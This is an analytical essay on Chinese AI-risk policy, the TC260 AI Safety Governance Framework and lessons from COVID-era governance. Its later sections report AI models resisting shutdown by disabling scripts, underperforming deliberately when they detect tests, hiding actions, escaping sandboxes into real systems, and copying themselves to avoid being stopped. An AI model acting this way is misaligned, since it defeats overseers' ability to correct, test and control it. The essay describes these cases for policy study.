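# How Chinese Policymakers and Researchers Frame AI Risks, and the Lessons They Draw from COVID-Era Governance

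## Who speaks about AI risk in China, and what COVID-era governance was

Since about 2020, Chinese leaders, regulators and scientists have published a growing number of statements on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). These cover politically sensitive content, fraud, unemployment, AI-assisted weapons and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Most of the statements date from the COVID-19 pandemic or just after it. The pandemic was also the largest recent test of how the Chinese state handles a fast-moving danger, and people inside and outside China have used it to argue about how the state will or should handle AI.

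### The people and bodies that publish positions

The leadership of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which includes General Secretary Xi Jinping, the Politburo and the larger Central Committee, sets policy direction but rarely discusses AI risk at length. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, the leadership called for "technology monitoring, early risk warning, and emergency response systems". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* rates this as one of the most specific passages on AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to that time.

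The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes most of the binding rules. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), by two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. According to their longer history, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the Ministry of Science and Technology led from 2017 to early 2020, when the government mainly wanted investment, and the CAC then took over. After 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, gained influence. Signature order is one measure of bureaucratic influence in China, and the commission signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second, behind the CAC and ahead of five other bodies.

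Two technical bodies under the CAC, TC260 (the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards) and CNCERT (the national cyber emergency team), released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework is a non-binding classification of AI risks and countermeasures, and universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it. CNCERT also addresses the public directly. In 2026 it issued warnings about OpenClaw, an AI agent (software that carries out tasks for its user), and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on them more than 100,000 times, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CNCERT now publishes separate guidance for ordinary users, enterprises, cloud providers and developers.

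State think tanks do groundwork for ministries. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institution at the industry ministry, appears most often in this field. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, examines a CAICT white paper and three other translated texts. Creemers found that such state-adjacent experts share a pattern of studying the technology's features, weighing its gains and risks, and then prescribing how policy should steer it towards goals the leadership has already set. A CAICT report is therefore likely to work within official priorities.

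Scientists can speak more freely. They work at state-backed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and at universities, especially Tsinghua in Beijing. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, also represents several of these institutions abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the association describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

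*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) argues that professors' opinions matter in China's one-party state because academics fill the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese executives have less appetite, and less freedom, than American ones to shape public debate. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* similarly argues that a "world of ideas" frames policy before officials write it. Singer and Sheehan recount the best-documented example, from 2023. In April, the CAC published draft rules that would have held all training data and outputs to a standard of truth and accuracy that no developer could meet. Scholars held roundtables and published amendments, companies lobbied quietly, and the final text in July adopted many of the experts' suggestions. The episode shows experts getting a rule loosened, but it is weaker evidence that they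 could get one tightened.

*AI Policy in China*, by Concordia AI staff member Ng, describes Concordia as a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. Its newsletter and annual reports are a main way English-language readers learn about Chinese positions. The organization also runs safety forums and tests models for dangerous capabilities, so it has a stake in the subject it reports on.

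### Which texts bind, and which only signal

Chinese texts on AI differ greatly in force. From the most binding to the least, they fall into seven kinds.

1. Law. In 2025 the national legislature added a passage on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. It appears in a chapter on state support and promotion, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds in it no new binding obligations for developers. China has no general AI law.
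2. Regulation. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, of July 2023, do impose duties on companies. In strict Chinese usage they are departmental rules, a step below the regulations of the State Council, the cabinet.
3. Plan. The 15th Five-Year Plan covers 2026 to 2030. Such plans shape budgets, regulatory agendas and the incentives of officials for years, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) explains, but a company cannot break one in the way it can break a rule.
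4. Standard. TC260's Basic Safety Requirements for generative AI services became a national standard in 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it, and the introduction to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts on companies that compete so hard and release models so fast.
5. Non-binding framework. The AI Safety Governance Framework is the leading example.
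6. Speech. At the World AI Conference in July 2026 Xi called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The quotation comes from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo in which an American research institute collected statements that suggest Chinese willingness to cooperate.
7. Personal opinion. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, used a long article in *People's Daily* in 2026 to propose regular drills for AI emergencies. He still belongs to a national advisory body, but he no longer runs a ministry.

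Texts low on this list still matter despite their weaker legal force, because they feed into those above them. TC260 issued a technical document on generative AI in February 2024, turned it into a draft national standard that May, and finalised the standard in April 2025. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) records this sequence and a recent habit of withholding the full text of new standards for months. Ng calls these standards voluntary, but a binding rule gives them force. A company must file any public model with the CAC before launch and meet the CAC's standards in the process, as the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, points out.

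Party documents are hard to rank by legal force. Ng counts Central Committee plenum resolutions among the most authoritative indications of what the leadership thinks, although they are not statutes and no court applies them. Wording sometimes moves from less authoritative documents into more authoritative ones. In 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry wrote that AI must always remain under human control. That was soft law from one ministry, and Sheehan cautions against reading it as the view of the top leadership. In October 2023 Xi used nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative. Similarly, "monitoring, early warning and emergency response" moved from the Politburo session of April 2025 into the Five-Year Plan eleven months later.

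### Safety or security: the word *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" (freedom from accidents) and "security" (protection from hostile acts and political threats). A translator working into English has to choose between them, and the choice can change what a Chinese official appears to worry about.

The clearest case is the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度 in the July 2024 resolution of the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee that sets economic and social policy for about five years. The official English version in the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央關於進一步全面深化改革* (2024) reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". An English reader thinks of accidents and perhaps of systems that escape control. If the translation said "security", the clause would seem to concern hackers, foreign rivals or politically dangerous content. The Chinese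 word 安全 can mean either, and the grammar doesn't settle which is meant. The first half of the same sentence also contains 安全, and there the official translators wrote "cybersecurity".

The context of the AI clause clarifies the meaning of *anquan* better than a dictionary does. The clause comes last in item 51 of the resolution, a paragraph on public emergencies in which *anquan* occurs seven times. The translators rendered it as "security" in the heading, as "safety" for workplaces, food and drugs, and as both for biology ("biosafety and biosecurity"). Sheehan infers that the leadership had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, and he notes that the resolution deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. Later official commentary fits this reading less neatly. A Party explainer covered jobs, privacy and the norms of international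 relations, while a later *People's Daily* article called for research into frontier safety technology, meaning safety methods for the most capable general-purpose models.

In other texts, the political sense of *anquan* clearly dominates. The China Media Project examined the 2025 standards for generative AI, which also carry the label *anquan*, and found a list of 31 risks with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. It warns Western researchers against assuming that a Chinese pledge on "AI safety" means the same thing as an American laboratory's. Sheehan and the China Media Project are reading different texts, so both can be right about their own, but the meaning of *anquan* in one text may not hold in the other.

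Translators differ in how they choose between "safety" and "security". In CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper 2019 Edition* (2019), the translator states that debatable cases default to "security". The newsletter ChinAI uses both words in the title of a 2025 CAICT report, "AI Safety/Security Governance". How often "AI safety" appears in English translations of Chinese documents therefore depends partly on translators' choices.

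### From SARS to the end of zero-COVID

Two epidemics of coronavirus disease, which began about seventeen years apart, form the background to comparisons between public health and AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2002 to July 2003 | SARS spreads from Guangdong province. Officials understate the outbreak until April 2003, when the leadership removes the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. |
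| 2003 to 2007 | The state builds its emergency management system, the plans, bodies and laws for disasters, accidents, epidemics and public-security incidents. |
| 31 December 2019 | Health authorities in Wuhan announce a cluster of pneumonia cases. |
| 20 January 2020 | The physician Zhong Nanshan confirms on state television that the new virus passes between people. |
| 23 January to 8 April 2020 | The government locks down Wuhan, a city of about 11 million. |
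| From February 2020 | Cities introduce the health code, a phone-based colour code that decides whether a person may move about. |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Under zero-COVID, officials try to suppress every outbreak through mass testing, tracing, quarantine and lockdown. Shanghai spends about two months under lockdown in spring 2022. |
| November 2022 | Protests against the controls break out in several cities. |
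| 7 December 2022 | The central government drops most testing requirements and lets people with mild infections isolate at home. |
| 8 January 2023 | China ends quarantine for arriving travellers and downgrades the legal status of the disease. |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in the middle of the protests and within weeks of the exit from zero-COVID, and Chinese policymakers concluded that their companies had fallen behind. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October. China's economy grew 3.1 percent in 2022, against 8.4 percent in 2021. Singer and Sheehan describe a loosening of AI policy from late 2022 and attribute it to economic weakness and the technological gap. They treat the protests as one more reason recovery was urgent. The timing alone therefore does not show that the CCP learned from the failure of zero-COVID to regulate AI more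 lightly, because these other pressures could also explain the change.

### How COVID enters the argument about AI

Some Chinese officials and scholars explicitly draw lessons for AI from the pandemic. Such a statement is good evidence of what the writer believes, or at least of what the writer thinks will persuade readers. How much it reveals about policy depends on the writer's position and the kind of text.

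Borrowed institutions are another link between COVID-era governance and AI policy. Officials can apply to AI a procedure that the state built for epidemics and other disasters without mentioning COVID. In the Third Plenum resolution, for example, the sentence just before the one on AI promises monitoring, early warning and risk control for biological dangers, and neither sentence refers to the pandemic. Chinese emergency management also covers floods and factory explosions, so the shared vocabulary shows that the drafters class AI among public emergencies, but the claim that COVID led them to do so is an inference.

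Outsiders also make comparisons, as when Singer and Sheehan briefly treat zero-COVID and the crackdown on technology companies after 2020 as parts of a single pattern of assertive state intervention. This comparison may help explain how the Chinese state behaves, but it is not evidence that Chinese policymakers connect the two.

Governing AI, which means regulating it as a source of risk, is different from governing with AI, which means using it as a tool of the state. The CAC governs AI when it makes developers register their algorithms and assess their own services. The two have different histories in China. Between 2017 and early 2020, the government deployed AI-powered surveillance widely but placed few limits on the industry. More recently, officials have used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to help search for missing people.

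Whatever part AI played in the health code, the code was a tool for sorting and steering people. Its record is evidence about the state's capacity to use data against an epidemic, but much weaker evidence about whether the same state could find a dangerous flaw in an AI model and stop the model's release. In practice, the same people can treat AI as both a tool and a source of risk. At the annual session of China's legislature and its advisory body in March 2026, three delegates from the cybersecurity and telecoms industries warned about AI-driven attacks, and one feared that AI could escape human control. All three recommended more use of AI in cyber defence.

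## The official position: AI must develop and stay under control

China's leaders want the country to develop AI quickly and keep it under control, and they describe the two aims as a single task. The standard phrase is 发展和安全并重, "equal weight to development and *anquan*". TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) repeats the phrase but also ranks the aims, calling innovation and development the first priority, and risk prevention the starting point and purpose of governance.

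### Why falling behind counts as a danger

The phrase reflects a worry about national weakness. China has an ageing population and persistent deflationary pressure, and Sheehan and Singer note that the leadership hopes AI can help with both. Its AI+ Plan aims to spread the technology through the economy, society and government. A country without strong AI of its own also depends on foreign suppliers who can cut it off, and its networks are exposed to attackers with better tools than its defenders have. On this view, slow development and a serious accident would both be failures of *anquan*, so safeguards have to advance together with the technology.

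Both fears about dependence appear in version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. One risk TC260 lists is that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software, tools and services. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, singles out this clause because TC260 lists a foreign government's policy among the technology's inherent flaws. TC260 also writes that AI's uneven development across the world upsets the balance of capability in cyberspace.

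On 13 September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that the most capable American AI systems, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger the computer networks that China's essential services depend on, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He called for AI security to be strengthened comprehensively.

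Xi set out both halves of the position at the Politburo study session of April 2025, saying that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. He said China must face up to its gaps, redouble its efforts and master core technologies such as advanced chips and basic software. He also called for laws, policies, rules of use and ethical norms, along with systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

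In May 2025 the State Council's information office published China's first white paper on national security. It rests on Xi's "holistic national security concept", a doctrine that extends security (*anquan*) from armies and borders to the economy, culture, technology and many other fields. The doctrine's foundation is political security, meaning the rule of the CCP and the socialist system, and it requires officials to plan development and security together. A shortage of advanced chips and a chatbot that turns its users against the Party can therefore both count as AI risks, because under the doctrine both weaken the state.

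It's less clear that the two aims carry equal weight. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development, in rhetoric and in practice. The wording of version 3.0, a year later, gives no reason to revise that judgement. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, defends the arrangement in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). He argues that there is no fixed balance between safety and innovation, and that the level of precaution should depend on the specific risks people discover as they innovate. He adds that innovation without safety could become destructive.

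Wen's approach lets regulators adapt but leaves open when they would stop a project. TC260 sets a minimum standard in the first of its five principles, under which authorities should act promptly on risks to the rights of the public, the public interest, national security, or human survival and development. The principle doesn't define when a developer must halt.

### Xi in Shanghai and the reply to American researchers

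Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 was his fullest recent statement on the subject. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) summarises it under four heads:

- innovation, with encouragement for open-source models (models that anyone may download and modify)
- risk awareness, and AI that is secure and always under human control
- respect for the diversity of civilisations
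- global governance, with an important role for the United Nations and help for poorer countries.

Xi's remarks on risk cover two different concerns. He asked for AI to remain under human control, and in the same passage he urged all sides to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. Xi named no country, but Chinese officials commonly make this complaint about American technology restrictions.

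Xi also posed four "questions of the times", listed in Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). He asked how humans can get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how adaptive governance can deal with ethical problems, and how everyone can benefit from AI while the divide between countries widens. Two months later, TC260 presented version 3.0 as part of the search for answers.

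Xi, in turn, appears to have borrowed terms from a technical committee. According to The Straits Times, he told the authorities in Shanghai to watch both the "intrinsic" and the "derivative" risks of AI. TC260 had already used these categories in its framework, though this doesn't prove that his wording came from the committee.

The Foreign Ministry used the same vocabulary on 15 September 2026, when journalists asked about warnings from the American AI industry, which ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes. Jacob Coxon, who had just left the American developer Anthropic, said that people building advanced AI seriously believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that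 progress should be slower.

Guo Jiakun, the ministry's spokesperson, replied that Beijing had "noted" the remarks. He said the speed of AI development made it more important to calibrate regulation and to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role. As evidence that China was acting, he pointed to version 3.0 of the framework, which TC260 had released the day before.

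Guo neither endorsed nor disputed the forecasts of extinction. He accepted loss of control as a proper subject for governments and moved on to who should govern AI. His list of Chinese efforts (laws, policies, rules of use, ethics) closely follows Xi's list of April 2025, so the reply is better evidence of an established position than of a new policy. Beijing also gave up little by making it. Donald Trump had dismissed the warnings a day earlier as a "global warming scam", a summit in Washington was approaching, and a calm statement in favour of safeguards made China look like the more responsible power. Such a statement can reflect diplomatic advantage, real concern or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the text alone.

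### How the framework sorts and grades risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* is the most detailed official account of what could go wrong with AI. Its stated purpose is partly diplomatic. Version 1.0 (2024) was meant to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies, researchers and others. TC260 has also provided each version in English.

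Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that version 2.0 was written mainly for readers in China. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at a United Nations meeting the following week, which would have offered a foreign audience. Version 1.0 had also led to a draft plan for Chinese technical standards within four months. Version 3.0 again came out at the cybersecurity week, but the Foreign Ministry cited it to foreign journalists within a day, so it now clearly serves both audiences.

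| Version | Release | Main content or additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Risks inherent in AI and risks from its use; a possible future in which AI competes with humans for control |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Wider effects on society, such as lost jobs; open models; a fuller treatment of weapons and loss of control; principles for grading risks |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Separate headings for AI agents and robots; reported cases of models that evaded control; a management scheme for agents |

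TC260 now sorts risks into three classes, and in version 3.0 it gives a reason for each.

Inherent risks come from defects in AI, which is still a new technology. For example, a model may "hallucinate", or produce false statements, because it makes statistical judgements from limited data. Inherent risks also include biased algorithms, faulty chips, and training data that has been stolen or poisoned (altered by an attacker to change the model's behaviour).

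Application risks exist because AI is a tool that people can misuse or use carelessly. TC260's examples include robots in surgery, transport and industry, which may injure someone if they misread their surroundings or if the model steering them hallucinates.

Derivative risks, which the English version of the framework also calls "secondary", concern society as a whole. They arise because AI imitates and extends human intelligence and so affects social structure, the environment, culture and ethics. Version 2.0's drafters gave the example of labour, whose value as a factor of production falls as machines replace it. TC260 also classes AI escaping human control as a derivative risk.

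The classes overlap most on loss of control. Version 3.0 treats a model that refuses a user's instructions as an inherent risk, an agent that starts a cyberattack on its own as an application risk, and an AI that escapes human control altogether as a derivative risk. This split is practical because engineers, operators and governments would each have different things to do. But it also makes loss of control harder to find for anyone who reads only one chapter, and harder to compare with other concerns.

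Grading is a separate step. It tells regulators how much effort a given use of AI deserves. TC260 looks at three factors:

1. the scenario, or what the system does and where
2. the scale, or how widely people use it
3. the level of intelligence, or how capable and autonomous it is.

Authorities then match the safeguards to the grade. A model that drafts advertisements for one small company would presumably rank low on scenario and scale. The same model would rank high on both if a grid operator used it to balance electricity across several provinces.

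The grading principles date from version 2.0. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European standards project in China, lists them among that version's most significant changes. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather general and "a bit bureaucratic", and note that its drafters expect each sector's regulators to adapt it. OhmyNews lists a five-level scale among the additions in version 3.0, which would make the scale a refinement of the existing method.

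This method suits a hospital or a bank better than an AI laboratory, because two of its three factors, scenario and scale, describe a system already in use. Some of the most alarming cases TC260 reports in version 3.0 occurred during testing, when the model had no public users. Only the remaining factor, the level of intelligence, would clearly flag such a model as dangerous. OhmyNews draws a related contrast with the United States Congress, which is debating audits of developers, "kill switches" and a ban on superintelligence. American legislators focus mainly on how powerful a model is, while Chinese regulators also consider what it does.

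### What version 2.0 added

Sheehan and Singer compared the first two versions and found the largest changes in three areas: open models, effects on work and society, and catastrophic risks.

Version 2.0 warns of a loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It says that AI models are trained on vast amounts of text, some of which has both peaceful and military uses, and that many systems can also retrieve outside documents while composing an answer (retrieval-augmented generation). Extremists and terrorists could use such a system to collect knowledge they would otherwise struggle to find. Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training inevitably brings in such knowledge. Version 2.0 proposes keeping sensitive material in these fields out of the training data. This addresses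 training better than retrieval, because a model trained without such material may still retrieve a dangerous document.

Open models posed a more awkward problem because Chinese companies release many of them and the government has generally supported this. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. A defect in an open base model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. For the spread of defects, the drafters proposed only that developers strengthen their assessment of it. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying but still consider the admission significant.

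Version 2.0 also expanded the passages on loss of control. According to The Straits Times, version 1.0 had raised the possibility that a future AI could obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Version 2.0 added that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence could trigger this. It also added the governing principle "trusted application, preventing loss of control" and an appendix on trustworthy AI, which opens with the demand that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, version 2.0 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control", mechanisms that let an operator halt a system at once.

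Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese commentary that the discussion of extreme risks was among the document's most important updates. In his view, it brought existential dangers into policymakers' considerations. Experts who publish such commentaries often have some influence on what follows, but the document itself is not binding on companies.

### What changed in version 3.0

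TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in Jinan on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an official notice on the Xinhua news agency's website, the drafters worked under CAC guidance and kept the basic sequence of classifying risks, addressing them with technology and then governing them by broader means. They also updated the list of risks and adjusted the remedies.

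The most visible change concerns agents. Wen explains that large models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An agent that books a trip or repairs software needs passwords, tools and memory, and attackers can exploit all three. TC260 therefore sets out four kinds of agent risk.

- Identity and permissions: someone steals the agent's credentials, or its owner gives it more authority than the task requires.
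- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands what the user wants, or an attacker diverts it to another goal.
- Use of tools: an attacker tampers with a tool, or with the answers that the tool returns.
- Memory: the agent keeps false, corrupted or private information and acts on it later.

A new appendix covers how to manage agents from creation to retirement. According to OhmyNews, an operator should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for dangerous operations, and withdraw the agent's credentials when it is retired. The commentary compares this to how an organisation hires staff, delegates authority to them and handles their departure.

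"Embodied AI", chiefly robots and vehicles, also has its own heading. Besides injuries, TC260 worries that if one warehouse robot or drone fails, or an attacker takes it over, the fault may spread through the group and stop the whole system. Wen sees a structural shift in governance here, from regulating real-world activities that people had moved online to regulating online actions that cause physical effects.

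The treatment of loss of control changed in content as well as length. In 2024 the drafters described what a future system might do, whereas in 2026 they describe behaviour that industry reports attribute to existing models. Some models reportedly refused to shut down when told to stop, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue a task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed badly or hid what they had done. In one kind of case, a model trying to improve its test score broke out of its isolated environment and entered real outside systems.

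TC260 names no company, but the last description fits the intrusion of July 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and the timing makes a connection likely. Chinese models have raised similar concerns. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test enclosure at the British AI Security Institute in August. TC260 relies on other people's reports for these cases rather than its own tests, so they show what the committee takes seriously but add nothing to the original findings. From them it concludes, as many foreign researchers do, that a good result in a safety evaluation means less than it used to if a model can recognise a test and hide its abilities.

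The preface of version 3.0 goes further than these cases. TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Researchers abroad call this recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, and these speed up the next round. In the preface, TC260 calls for attention and vigilance but doesn't propose limiting or pausing such work.

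TC260 also says that developers of closed models design the safeguards alone, so outsiders can't easily inspect them and users can't adjust them. With open models, it says, users may remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer can't send a fix to every copy. Both criticisms are sound, though the one about closed models also suits China, whose companies compete mainly with open models.

Some changes concern the work of regulators. The drafters encourage "sandboxes", controlled settings in which companies may try new products under supervision, and OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 includes entry criteria for each field and conditions for exemption from liability. State television's report on the release, carried in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), stresses that measures should match the grade of risk and be practical to carry out. Version 3.0 assumes that someone can perform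 basic tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails, but in the same report Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, admits that China still lacks regular professional tests of these kinds.

The principle on loss of control now names runaway agents as a prominent risk. It also calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, nearly the same list Xi gave the Politburo in 2025. Neither the preface nor the five principles mention COVID-19 or SARS, so any link to the pandemic is again an inference. OhmyNews, an outside observer, likens China's early rules for agents to an immune system that forms before the pathogen arrives, but it doesn't mention COVID either.

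### Political content as an AI risk

Version 3.0 also covers dangers that rarely appear in Western lists of AI risks. According to OhmyNews, these include unlawful information that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" (attempts to shape how a population thinks), "information cocoons" in which people see only what they already like, and damage to cultural diversity. The appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

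Political content counts as a risk partly because the 2025 white paper treats political security as the foundation of national security. Under that doctrine, a machine that writes persuasive criticism of the Party for millions of people threatens the state. Another reason is that the CAC, which guides the framework, regulated online speech before it regulated AI, and already had rules, staff and habits for dealing with forbidden content.

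There is also a technical reason to put dangerous and politically sensitive output in one official category. TC260 describes attackers who insert malicious instructions to get a model past its guardrails and make it produce "unlawful information". Under Chinese law, that term covers fraud and incitement to terrorism, but also political speech that most democracies protect. Engineers use many of the same methods to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent as they do to stop it from discussing the 1989 Tiananmen protests. They filter training data, train the model to refuse, and check its answers. A single category is therefore convenient for a company.

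The space given to content risks varies by document. In version 3.0, TC260 lists seventeen inherent risks, and only two of them mention the output of unlawful information. Another covers models that break rules, deceive testers or refuse instructions, and is accompanied by a box of reported cases. The chapter on application risks opens with agents, robots and cyberattacks, and turns to ideological security only later. But the number of entries is a poor guide to priorities. Sheehan and Singer raised the same difficulty about version 2.0, which covered nearly thirty risks without showing how the CCP ranks them.

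The documents with legal force give a clearer ranking. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and describe privacy, discrimination and jobs as supplementary. The 2025 generative AI standards support this view, with "core socialist values" at the top of their list of risks. The non-binding framework gives the fullest treatment of catastrophic risk, which is the risk of an event that kills or injures many people or causes losses on the scale of a major natural disaster. In version 3.0, TC260 asks for active study of common norms for such risks, which is much weaker than a duty to test for them.

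### Safety or censorship

Critics can therefore object that "AI safety" in China is partly a programme of censorship. They can object to how institutions use the term without doubting the sincerity of Chinese scientists. When companies must pass political tests before a launch, much of their safety work will go into passing them, and a model that never offends the Party may still help someone build a weapon. State television describes content recognition and traceability as ways to make AI risks visible and manageable, but the same tools also help officials find out who said what.

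The term "alignment" is also ambiguous. TC260 warns that false or biased training data can disturb a model's "value alignment". Researchers abroad use alignment to mean that a system pursues the goals its designers intend. Where the state decides which values are acceptable, an aligned model also repeats the official view. Foreign governments and laboratories that cooperate with China on "AI safety" have good reason to ask which of these aims they are supporting.

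Defenders of the framework reply that the newer versions also deal with dangers that experts everywhere recognise. A model that disables its own shutdown script or gives a terrorist useful advice about pathogens is a problem regardless of politics. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, says Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. His organisation works to bring the two sides together, which gives him a reason to stress agreement, but a comparison of the three versions supports him, as the passages on weapons, deception and escape have become longer and more concrete each year.

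Sheehan and Singer think the Party fears that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's control. For a government that holds power as the CCP does, a rogue AI system and an uncensored one are both failures of control. This can make Beijing take the technical danger more seriously than a government that sees AI mainly as a business. It also means that a promise to keep AI "under human control" leaves open which humans will control it and who could stop them if they misused it.

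The defenders' reply describes Chinese experts' worries well, but it is weaker on what the state enforces. That gap may be starting to narrow for AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. It requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and leaves the final decision with the user. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, asked for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Outlook India also reports that China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse expects to be the first in the world. If the final text includes compulsory tests for shutdown and containment, loss of control will gain some of the legal weight that political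 content already has.

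## Researchers on catastrophic risk

China's binding rules focus mainly on political content, but several of its best-known AI scientists worry most about catastrophe. They disagree about how it would happen. Some expect a capable system to deceive or surpass the people who run it. Others fear that criminals and terrorists will use a system that follows their instructions, and still others think engineers have already lost control of fairly simple models. The remedies they propose range from pausing development to better engineering.

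### Deception, extinction and self-improvement

Andrew Yao (姚期智), a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. According to MIRI, he warned in June 2025 that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough, and he called for attention to "existential risks". A deceptive model could pass its safety tests while pursuing some other goal, which is why TC260 now trusts such tests less.

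"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (*Science*, May 2024), by Yao and 24 co-authors, including Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, describes how an AI model could come to pursue unwanted goals. Developers train a model with a reward signal, a score for good behaviour, which rarely captures everything they want. The model may therefore learn to earn a high score without doing what they intended. Training data also never covers every situation, so a model may pursue unwanted goals when it meets something new. A model pursuing such a goal could win people's trust, acquire resources and influence decision-makers, and it could copy itself across servers to avoid being stopped. The English text and a Chinese translation appear in Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024).

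The co-authors add that an AI system could gain power without scheming for it, because companies, governments and armies may give autonomous systems important roles to improve efficiency. They argue that in either case people could irreversibly lose control, and that the worst outcome is human extinction.

Zeng Yi (曾毅), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, talks about extinction more directly. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that the risk exists in both the short and long term. MIRI's excerpt gives his reason only for the long term: people have not given a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) a practical reason to protect them, and finding one may take decades. In a 2024 interview he said that such a system would see humans as humans see ants. On this account, AI could destroy humanity through indifference rather than malice. In April 2026, on a panel with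 the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said that scientists have no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

Xue Lan (薛澜) studies public policy and heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. In a *People's Daily* interview of July 2026, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), he divided AI risks into misuse, loss of control and systemic risk (AI's effects on different parts of society). He called loss of control the most concerning. In his view, misuse and loss of control have already begun to appear, while systemic risk is only starting to, because society hasn't yet adopted AI on a truly large scale.

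He particularly fears a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers. He said that nobody would then know how capable the model might become, and that people must avoid reaching that stage. He noted that a growing number of people in the industry are asking whether it is time to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he described the danger of self-improvement but gave no opinion on a pause. He was firmer that humans must keep ultimate control of AI systems and never delegate value judgements to them.

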